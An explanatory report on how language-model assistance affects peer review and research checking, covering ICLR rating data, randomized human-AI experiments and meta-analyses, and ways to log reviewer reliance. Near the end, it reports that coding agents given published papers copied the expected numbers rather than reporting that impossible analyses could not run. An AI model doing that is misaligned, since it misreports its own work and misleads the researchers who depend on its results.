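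A single held-out rating is a noisy measure of quality. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that two reviewers' ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a correlation of only 0.15 before the authors replied and 0.33 after the discussion. Many papers in the lowest group must have received a low rating by chance. This noise flattens the lines for both assisted and unassisted reviews, so it does not make the comparison unfair.

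The correlation also gives a rough estimate of how much flatter the assisted line was. If two reviewers' ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.33, papers that the held-out reviewer rated 3 and 8 should differ by about 5 × 0.33, or 1.7 points, in another reviewer's ratings. Assisted ratings were 0.45 points higher for the low-rated papers, which reduces the difference to about 1.2 points and would leave roughly three-quarters of the slope. Assisted ratings probably lost less of their usefulness for ranking papers than the slope suggests, because they also varied less. On human-written papers, their standard deviation was 1.55, compared with 1.74 for unassisted ratings. Adjusting for this, their correlation with the held-out rating is about 0.27 instead of 0.33.

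Russo Latona and colleagues had found a similar pattern using GPTZero. Among reviews of the same ICLR 2024 submission, scores in assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, and 0.45 points higher when another human reviewer had given the submission a 1. This supports the finding because GPTZero works differently from the other detector, but both groups of researchers used ICLR 2024 data.

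### Effects on which papers got in

Sharma and colleagues also checked how often unassisted and assisted reviews agreed with the conference's final decision. They counted a rating above 5 as a vote to accept and anything else as a vote to reject. Unassisted reviews matched the decision 77.7% of the time and assisted reviews 73.8%.

A gap of four points is larger than it may seem. About 68% of the ICLR reviews in the data were of papers that the conference did not accept, so a reviewer who rejected everything would match about 68% of decisions. However, agreement with decisions depends on how lenient reviewers are as well as how well they tell good papers from bad. Among papers that the held-out reviewer had rated 5, just below the acceptance threshold, 91.6% of the assisted reviews' mismatches were votes to accept a paper that ICLR turned down. Assisted reviewers could have ranked these papers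 as well as anyone and still matched fewer decisions because they were slightly too lenient.

Higher scores from reviewers who used language models may have helped some papers get accepted. Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none, the same number of reviews, and identical other scores. The paper with the assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if its other ratings averaged between 5 and 6. Matching on the other scores removes many differences between the papers, but it cannot show whether the assisted reviewers would have scored as generously without a model.

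### GPT-4o on its own

None of this shows what the models had suggested to the reviewers. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o review, on its own, a random sample of 540 ICLR 2025 papers, using the conference's guidelines and no instruction to be harsh or lenient. Its average rating barely changed with paper quality, staying between 6 and 7 at almost every level. ICLR's scale has no 7, so if the model used only the permitted values, it must have given a mixture of 6s and higher ratings. The gap between GPT-4o and the human reviewers was largest on the weakest papers.

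The table shows how far each kind of review was above the human ratings of the same papers.

| Kind of review | Human-written papers | Model-assisted papers | Extra kindness to model-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.623 | 2.248 | 0.625 |
| Assisted reviews | 0.244 | 0.340 | 0.096 |

Sharma and colleagues report that the extra kindness fell by "roughly 85%", from 0.625 to 0.096. This figure compares how much the two kinds of review favoured one group of papers over another. It doesn't measure how much of the lost ability to tell good papers from bad was restored by human reviewers, because a reviewer could eliminate the favouritism without ranking any papers better. For example, if a reviewer gave every paper a 5, the ratings would show no favouritism but wouldn't separate good papers from bad.

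The other two columns both fall by about 85%. Leniency towards human-written papers drops from 1.623 to 0.244 points, and leniency towards model-assisted papers drops from 2.248 to 0.340. So on average, the assisted ratings were about 15% of the way from the human ratings to GPT-4o's. The two samples contain different papers, so the close match between the percentages may be partly luck.

A direct measure of restored discrimination would be

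(*D*assisted − *D*model) / (*D*unassisted − *D*model),

where *D* is the AUC, or another measure of ranking, for each kind of review of the same papers. Sharma and colleagues do not report an AUC. If GPT-4o's slope was close to zero, the rough estimate above would put the recovery in slope at around three-quarters, but only if the assisted reviewers started from suggestions like GPT-4o's.

### When area chairs used models

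Area chairs seem to have used models even more than reviewers did. By the 15% criterion, 49% of ICLR's 2025 metareviews were assisted. Sharma and colleagues compared papers with the same average rating, reviewer disagreement and research area, and found that those with assisted metareviews had about 1.24 times the odds of acceptance. That is the difference between a 50% chance and about a 55% chance. The published margin of error is too small for a dataset of this size, but the difference would very likely stay above zero with a realistic one.

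When GPT-4o made decisions alone, using the reviews of 230 ICLR papers, it accepted 44 (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). Assisted metareviews were more generous than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if area chairs had been copying decisions like these. GPT-4o's decisions also matched the conference's less often when the metareview was assisted (68.9%, compared with 76.9%), although with so few papers that difference could be chance.

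The model's harshness may be weak evidence of its judgement of the papers. ICLR had accepted every paper the model accepted, so all 63 disagreements were over papers that the model rejected and ICLR accepted. The model was instructed to give only a yes or no based on the reviews, and the instructions included neither the paper nor the number of papers the conference had room for. An area chair who used a different model, or requested a draft instead of a verdict, might have received a much more favourable answer.

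Area chairs may also have turned to models mainly after deciding to accept. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an acceptance often needs little more than a summary of favourable reviews, while a rejection has to be argued in detail. The ICML 2026 survey is consistent with this. Of the 72 area chairs who described how they had used a model, 47.2% mentioned polishing their writing and 45.8% combining the reviewers' views, but only 8.3% mentioned identifying strengths and weaknesses. These are self-reports from a different conference, but they make wholesale copying less likely.

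### Did the reviewers restore the discrimination?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that human involvement partly offsets the model's compression of scores. Reviewers may well have received a 6 for a weak paper, seen that it was wrong and lowered it, but nobody observed this, and several other processes would produce similar ratings.

Many reviewers may never have asked a model for a rating. Among the ICML 2026 reviewers who used one, 73.8% said they used it to edit or polish their own text, and 66.5% to understand the paper. Of all reviewers under the policy allowing limited use, 14.8% said a model had identified strengths or weaknesses for them, which the policy prohibited. Reviewers have a reason to under-report prohibited uses, even in an anonymous survey. Still, if most of them used a model only for wording, their ratings would distinguish good papers from bad ones as well as before, because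 the model played no part in them.

Some reviewers probably took criticisms from a model as well as wording, though they could still have chosen the rating themselves. Gusev extracted the individual criticisms from each review and counted those shared by two reviews of the same paper, as a percentage of the shorter list. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, this overlap was 3.0 percentage points higher between two reviews that MELD had flagged than between two unflagged ones. Polishing cannot fully explain that difference, because overlap rose by only 0.5 points when Gusev had a model polish older human reviews, and by 0.9 when the model rewrote them from an outline.

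Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers, but reviewers who chose to use a model may still differ from those who didn't. Assisted reviewers were slightly less confident in their assessments, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale for human-written papers. Perhaps using a model lowered their confidence, or perhaps unsure reviewers were more likely to ask for help. In the second case, their ratings might have been flatter even without a model. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that at ICLR 2025 the underlying judgements of two confident reviewers correlated at about 0.20, compared with 0.16 for two less confident ones.

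Emi saw a similar pattern in the ICLR 2026 reviews but drew the opposite conclusion from Sharma and colleagues. Reviews in which Pangram found more AI text tended to give higher scores. Emi argues that average scores would have been equal if reviewers had only been rewording their own opinions, so they must have been handing over their judgement as well. But this also assumes that heavy model users would otherwise have given the same scores as everyone else, and Emi's comparison does not even hold the paper constant.

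Random assignment can deal with this problem. ICML 2026 had two policies on language models, an arrangement that Sharma and colleagues criticised, and it randomly assigned some willing reviewers to either a ban or limited use. Kim and colleagues compared scores on 940 papers with reviews from both groups and found a difference of 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

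This is weaker evidence that assistance is harmless than it looks, because many reviewers did not follow their policy. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under limited use, so the policy changed how only about 13 reviews in 100 were written. If assistance raised a rating by *d* points, the two groups would differ by 0.13*d*, so the result is compatible with any *d* between about −0.5 and 0.55. The survey suggests a much larger difference in use, 22.5% compared with 91.5%, which would narrow the range to about ±0.1. The published comparison also combines weak and strong papers, although the ICLR gap was concentrated among the weak ones.

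Mistakes in classifying the reviews blur the picture further. If a fraction *a* of the reviews labelled assisted were really unassisted, and a fraction *u* of those labelled unassisted were really assisted, then

measured difference = (1 − *a* − *u*) × true difference,

provided the mistakes are unrelated to the ratings. With *a* at 0.3 and *u* at 0.15, a measured gap of 0.45 points on weak papers would mean a true gap of 0.82. Some of the discrimination in the "assisted" ratings would then belong to people who had not used a model. A reviewer who copied a model's rating but wrote the text personally would be misplaced as well, on the unassisted side.

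Reviewers who used language models may also have had some help from other reviewers in telling good papers from weak ones. ICLR's site overwrites a reviewer's first rating when it changes, so Sharma and colleagues had only the final ratings. They reason that most ratings never change, and that discussion brings reviewers' ratings closer together, which would hide a difference between the groups more often than create one. This seems right for the gap on weak papers. But Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings at ICLR 2025 and lowered only 1.5%, and that increases on accepted papers account for nearly all of the gain in agreement. A reviewer who had accepted a model's 6 for an excellent paper could have moved to an 8 after reading the other reviews. The final rating would then separate the paper from weaker ones, even though neither the model nor that reviewer had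 done so alone.

The automated test used one model and one set of instructions, while reviewers could have used any model and any instructions. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because it might have seen the original reviews in training. They also suggest that some reviewers may have told the model to be more critical, which could have lowered the ratings. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 still averaged 6.8 on ICLR 2026 papers that people had rated 4.3. However, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested three newer models that did separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Reviewers who used models like these would have had less to restore.

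### What accepting, editing and ignoring would each predict

Suppose unassisted reviewers give a weak paper a 4 on average and a good paper a 7, and the model gives both a 6.5. The table shows the average ratings that assisted reviewers with different habits would give.

| What the assisted reviewers did | Weak paper | Good paper |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted the model's rating | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| All ignored it and judged like other reviewers | 4.0 | 7.0 |
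| All edited it, ending 15% of the way from their own rating to the model's | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 15% accepted it and 85% ignored it | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| All ignored it, but were already kinder to weak papers | 4.4 | 7.0 |

The ICLR results show that not every reviewer accepted the model's judgment, at least if the models behaved like GPT-4o. They also show a gap on weak papers that would not exist if every reviewer had ignored the model and otherwise judged like their colleagues. The remaining three rows all fit the results, in which assisted reviews gave weak papers somewhat higher scores than unassisted reviews did, and good papers about the same scores. Real reviewers probably did a mixture of all three.

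These explanations call for different remedies. If a minority of reviewers accept the model's rating outright, most weak papers get a proper assessment and a few get almost none, so the conference needs to find the careless reviewers. If everyone edits the model's rating but stays too close to it, it might help to have reviewers rate the paper before they see the model's output. If the assisted reviewers were already more lenient, banning models would not change the scores.

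The spread of the ratings is another clue. Unassisted ratings of human-written ICLR papers had a mean of 5.12 and a standard deviation of 1.74. If every assisted reviewer had moved 15% of the way towards a constant 6.5, the standard deviation would have shrunk to 0.85 × 1.74, or about 1.48. If 15% had adopted the 6.5 and the rest had ignored it, it would have been about 1.68. The standard deviation of the assisted ratings was 1.55, between the two. But reviewers who dislike giving extreme ratings could produce the same figure without seeing a model's rating.

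To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know each reviewer's opinion before seeing the model's suggestion, the suggestion itself, and the reviewer's final rating. ICLR's records contain only the final rating.

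## Experiments that compare the model alone, the person alone and the two together

ICLR's reviewers chose whether to use a model, so the cause of the rating gap is uncertain. If reviewers are instead assigned at random to work with or without a model, the groups will be equally skilled and lenient on average, and any difference too large to be luck must come from working with the model.

An experiment that tests the person alone, the model alone and the two together can show whether each helped the other. The person helped if the pair did better than the model alone, and the model helped if the pair did better than the person alone. One can help while the other hurts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using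 the AI 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but people lowered the AI's by 4, so the combination would have looked like a success if the experiment had not tested the AI alone.

### Checking social-science papers with ChatGPT

In the largest experiment of this kind on scientific work, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly sorted 288 researchers into 103 teams, then randomly assigned each team one of three ways of working (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, June 2026). Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, and could upload the paper, code and data but not read them. The experiment ran over seven events from February to November 2024, when ChatGPT's main models were GPT-4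 and GPT-4o.

Each team had seven hours with a published paper in economics, political science or psychology. The team had to reproduce a few selected results using the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims. The times in the table cover only the teams that succeeded.

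| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes to first minor error | 142 | 140 | 158 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
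| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Ran two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Human teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced results far more often than AI-led teams, so human involvement clearly helped. Using ChatGPT had no measurable benefit for the human teams. Assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams on most outcomes, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. After adjustment for differences between the teams, assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors per team than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74).

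The recovery ratio can be calculated here, unlike with the ICLR data. For reproduction it is (91.4 − 37.1) / (93.9 − 37.1), or 96%. For major errors it is (0.74 − 0.23) / (1.70 − 0.23), or 35%. Giving people control restored nearly all of the lost ability to reproduce a result, but only about a third of the lost ability to find serious mistakes. The second figure matters more for judging papers, because the reproduction task didn't test whether teams could tell bad results from good ones. The organisers had already reproduced every result they selected.

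This figure is also less certain. The human-only advantage came largely from teams using Stata, a statistics program, and counts varied widely between teams. In the adjusted analysis, the gap in major errors between assisted and AI-led teams could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). Brodeur and colleagues also found that teams missed 85% of known errors on average. Assisted teams missed only 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, with a confidence interval from 5 points fewer to 14 points more.

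It is unclear why assisted teams found fewer major errors. The assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors, which counts against the most obvious explanation, over-reliance on ChatGPT, though these differences were not significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that strong coders may have tried harder in the human-only teams, while others left part of the responsibility to ChatGPT.

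The AI-led arrangement still involved people, who wrote the prompts and ran ChatGPT's code on their own computers when it could not run the analysis itself. The organisers trusted them not to look at the paper. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do.

### Scoring the reviews themselves

In an experiment presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference for research on scientific publishing, AI-assisted reviews scored highest. For *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski selected 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. Between July and September 2024, 60 people wrote reviews and another 73, the meta-reviewers, scored the reviews for quality from 0 to 5. Participants, who ranged from master's students to journal editors, were randomly assigned to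 these roles. The three AI tools were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3 and Symby, which comes from the company both authors work for.

Reviews by people alone scored 3.3.

| Tool | Tool alone | Tool with a person | Gain over the tool alone | Gain over people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The combination scored higher in both comparisons with every tool, but the congress abstract gives no margins of error for these averages, and a gap of 0.1 could easily be noise. The meta-reviewers' beliefs also made a large difference. Those who knew that AI might be involved gave an average of 3.0, while the rest gave 3.7, even though their accuracy at recognising AI-generated reviews was only 39%.

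Livaudais and Iourovitski list several limits of their study. They used a convenience sample from three quantitative fields, all participants worked in English and knew that researchers were studying them, and the quality scale was simple. The analysis also treated reviews of the same manuscript as if they were unrelated.

A more basic problem is that the scores measure the quality of the reviews, not the papers, and an excellent review can still give a paper an uninformative rating. Testing how well the ratings separate good papers from bad would require the rating in each review and a reference standard for each paper. The survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that authors and committee members at the AAAI-26 conference preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions.

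### What the meta-analyses found

Results from one task and one tool may not apply to others, so it helps to look at many experiments together. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than language models. The results are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

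People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This second comparison is strict and slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate how well the better one performs. If the person and the AI were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.14, as with 50 participants, the bias would be about 0.08, which is too small to explain the whole loss.

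The loss was in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). That estimate comes from 34 results, and the true gain could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. A peer review involves both kinds, since the reviewer chooses a rating and writes comments. Assistance could therefore improve the comments while making the ratings worse. This would fit the high scores at the Peer Review Congress and the slightly flatter ratings at ICLR, although neither study tested it.

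These experiments are now old, and there was some reason to hope that newer AI would be easier to work with, because the 2024 meta-analysis showed no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), was less encouraging. It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and by 26 October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

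Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person helped the AI. The analysis also excludes papers that have not been peer reviewed, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind today's. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

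Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. In those that included all three arrangements, clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

### When a person's correction helps

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The experiment on fake hotel reviews also had a bird-identification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81% on the birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The 17-point gain over the AI means that people corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per hundred images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good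 at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

Some arithmetic shows why the model's own skill matters so much. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of the items, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *f* of its right answers. The combined accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*,

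so the person improves on the model only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). This is the Human Correction condition again, written in terms of rates. If the model is right 60% of the time, the person has to correct errors at more than 1.5 times the rate of spoiling right answers. At 90% the required ratio is 9, and at 95% it is 19.

The invented reviewer who judged 100 papers alongside a model corrected 10 of its 22 errors and spoiled 4 of its 78 right verdicts, a net gain of 6. If the same reviewer worked at the same rates with a model that was right on 95 papers, they would correct about 2.3 errors and spoil about 4.9 right verdicts, and accuracy would fall to 92.4%. It would fall because there are fewer errors to catch and more right verdicts to spoil, even though the reviewer is no worse at the job. This reviewer breaks even with a model that is right about 90% of the time. The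 share of errors corrected, *c*, would probably fall too, because the errors that a strong model still makes tend to be hard ones. But a reviewer who knew how good the model was might override it less often.

Two medical examples show that doctors can gain little from working with a stronger model. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians, although that comparison was exploratory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because they gave the predictions too little weight.

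Combining a person and a model can improve accuracy more when they are similarly skilled but make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items, including questions about whether an AI had behaved deceptively or unsafely. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the people or the model had it would have scored 78.0%.

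People were less able to correct the model when they saw its answers. Those shown three candidate answers from Sonnet correctly answered 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The share of all items on which people could correct the model therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. On the questions Sonnet got right, people who saw its answers were 7.3 points more accurate, so the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving overall accuracy at 61.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may have contributed. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar behaviour on items where the model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

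People who do worse than an AI can still improve on its work. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered only slightly more than a third of the questions correctly on their own, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. People who could choose between AI answers reached 81.7%, perhaps because they could recognise a right answer that they could not have produced. In the Symby result, people also improved reviews by a tool that had outscored them.

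The gain when people are stronger also looks less certain than it did in 2024. In the 2026 analysis, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. When people are stronger, beating them is the same as beating the better of the two, so the newer data give little support to the earlier gain of 0.46, at least for generative AI.

Averaging ratings can let a weaker judge add information without overriding anyone. Suppose a person and a model rate papers separately, respond equally to quality, and make unrelated errors. Their average rating ranks papers better than the model's rating alone if the person's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times the model's. A person with larger errors can still help, but only if their ratings get less weight in the average. Medical diagnosis provides some evidence for this kind of pooling. The Max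 Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors.

### How stronger models change the comparison

In peer review, models and human reviewers were already close in accuracy in 2025. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, correctly classified 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions as accepted or rejected, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. Any comparison with final decisions favors the human reviewers, because their reviews inform those decisions. A newer model could well be more accurate than the average reviewer, and reviewers would then need to be more selective about overriding it than they were with GPT-4o.

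Reproducibility checks have changed even more. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave 221 tasks from 54 papers to two coding agents, which can run programs and fix problems without human help. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do something harder and rebuild the analyses of 48 papers without the original code. The three best agents' estimates still had the same sign as the published ones more than 85% of the time.

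The 78.0% is not directly comparable with the 37% for AI-led teams, because the papers were different and Alizadeh and colleagues kept only tasks with a dependable answer. Still, repeating the PNAS study with Claude Code would probably show a much smaller gap between assisted and AI-led teams on reproduction. To improve on a model that is right on 93.4% of tasks, a person checking it must correct its errors at more than 14 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. It is harder to say whether the gap in major errors would shrink as much, since Alizadeh and colleagues did not ask the agents to look for coding errors.

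Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the materials. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a person could catch this error without being better at statistics than the model, by checking that the number came from the code.

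## Measuring what reviewers do with suggestions: accept, edit or ignore

Most of the experiments above compared finished work, which shows whether a person improved on the model but not how. A team that missed a coding error while using ChatGPT may have believed a wrong answer from it, or may never have asked it about that part of the code. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the reviewer's judgement before and after each suggestion, which ICLR lacks.

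### What to log

Psychologists have a standard procedure for studying how people use advice, called the judge-advisor system. A person makes a decision, receives advice, and then makes a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. The experimenters also asked them to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the explanation.

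A conference could log nearly the same things: the reviewer's first rating, the model's suggestion, the final rating, the time spent before and after opening the suggestion, and what changed in the text. The entries below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Paper | First rating | Suggestion | Final rating | Minutes before / after | What the reviewer did with the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
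| A | 4 | 7 | 6 | 50 / 10 | Added one of the model's strengths |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 / 5 | Discarded it |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 45 / 40 | Kept most of it and rewrote the prose |
| D | None | 6 | 6 | 0 / 3 | Pasted it in |
| E | 4 | 7 | 3 | 50 / 15 | Kept one criticism |

If the log contained only suggestions and final ratings, B and D would look identical, since both reviewers submitted the model's 6. But B's reviewer had reached that rating alone, while D's had barely looked at the paper. C's reviewer spent 40 minutes editing without changing the rating, so labeling C only "edited" would be misleading. It is better to label the verdict and the text separately, which for C would give "ignored" and "edited". This matters in practice because most of the ICML reviewers who used a model said they used it to polish their writing.

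Times are harder to interpret than ratings. D's three minutes is too short to read a paper, but a long time may mean careful checking, a difficult paper, or a browser window left open. Timing the periods before and after the suggestion appears separately helps somewhat, because it shows whether the reviewer had done any reading before seeing the suggestion.

Confidence is also worth recording at both points. When a suggestion matches the reviewer's first rating, the rating rarely changes. In a trial with ten students, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that nobody altered a decision that the advice had confirmed, and the experimenters then stopped showing advice in those cases. A conference should still log the matching cases, because a reviewer who was unsure about a 6 may stop checking once the model also gives a 6, and that effect would appear only in the confidence ratings.

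The first rating, given before the reviewer sees the model's output, is the most useful entry and the hardest to get. Many reviewers open the output before they have an opinion, and having to write down a rating first may change what they do afterwards. A conference can check for this by asking a random half of its reviewers for a first rating and comparing the two halves' final ratings.

### Acceptance, and acceptance of right and wrong suggestions

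The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that end up as the final judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction and also uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can differ widely. The hypothetical reviewer who judged 100 papers alongside a model agreed with it from the start on 70 and switched to the model's judgment on 16 of the other 30. The agreement fraction is therefore 86% (86 of 100) and the switch fraction 53% (16 of 30). The agreement fraction is not a measure of the model's influence, because it includes the 70 papers on which the reviewer already agreed.

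Neither figure shows whether the reviewer was right to defer to the AI. Checking this requires a reference standard for each disagreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes, and the table fills them in for the same invented reviewer.

| First judgement | Suggestion | Reviewer kept the first judgement | Reviewer switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance: 10 | Over-reliance: 2 |
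| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance: 4 | Correct AI reliance: 14 |

Researchers summarise each row as a proportion. Relative self-reliance is 10 out of 12, or 83%, and relative AI reliance is 14 out of 18, or 78%. Both numbers are needed to describe a reviewer, because one who never followed the AI's suggestions would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one who always followed them would score the reverse.

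Without a record of first judgements, a conference can still calculate how often reviewers accepted right suggestions and how often they accepted wrong ones. The second rate can overstate automation bias, because it includes cases where the reviewer had already made the same mistake as the model. This reviewer accepted 12 of the model's 22 wrong verdicts (55%), but had made the same mistake on 10 of them before seeing the model's verdict, and abandoned a right answer on only two. Warning this reviewer to trust the model less would not correct the other ten.

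*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, favours a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By that definition, a reviewer who accepts everything from an excellent model is not relying on it appropriately, even if the results are excellent. The definition suits the problem here because the model would do just as well without that reviewer.

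### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, of which 70 are right. Reviewers X and Y each accept 80 of them.

| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 60 of 70 (86%) | 69 of 70 (99%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 of 30 (67%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Right suggestions overridden | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 10 | 19 |
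| Final judgements right | 70 | 88 |

X fixes ten of the model's errors but spoils ten of its right answers, so X scores 70, the same as the model alone. Y scores 88. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would see no difference between them. With an 80% acceptance rate, the score could be anywhere from 50, if all 20 overrides replace right suggestions, to 90, if all 20 replace wrong ones.

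X still has some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Someone who accepted 80 suggestions at random would on average keep 56 right ones and fix 6 wrong ones, for a total of 62 right answers. X does better than that, but the wrong answers X fixes don't make up for the right ones X loses.

These totals assume that overriding a wrong suggestion always corrects it and that overriding a right one always makes it wrong. That is true when the only verdicts are accept and reject. On a rating scale, a reviewer can replace an 8 that should have been a 5 with an equally wrong 2. If only half of the overrides of wrong suggestions produced the right answer, X would finish with 65, which is worse than the model alone, and Y with 78.5. The assumption also overstates the harm of some overrides, since changing a correct 6 to a 5 does little damage. For ratings, it makes more sense to measure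 how much closer to or further from the reference standard the final rating is than the suggestion was.

The percentages for wrong suggestions are each based on only 30 cases, so X's 67% and Y's 37% both have a margin of error of about 17 points. A conference reviewer handles a handful of papers, perhaps one or two with a wrong suggestion, so measures like these can describe a few hundred reviewers working under the same rules but can rarely identify a bad one. They also require knowing which suggestions were wrong, which is why experimenters often plant errors.

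### How far a rating moves

Much of this research treats reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. Ratings allow for compromise. The usual measure of it, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) takes from the psychology of advice, is the weight of advice:

weight = (final − first) / (suggestion − first).

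The weight measures how far the reviewer moved from the first rating toward the model's suggestion, where 0 means ignoring the suggestion and 1 means accepting it. For paper A in the log, the first rating is 4, the suggestion 7 and the final rating 6, so the reviewer moved two-thirds of the way and the weight is 0.67.

The anchored reviewer in the earlier example moved only 0.4 of the way from the model's 6 to their own rating, so they gave the suggestion a weight of 0.6.

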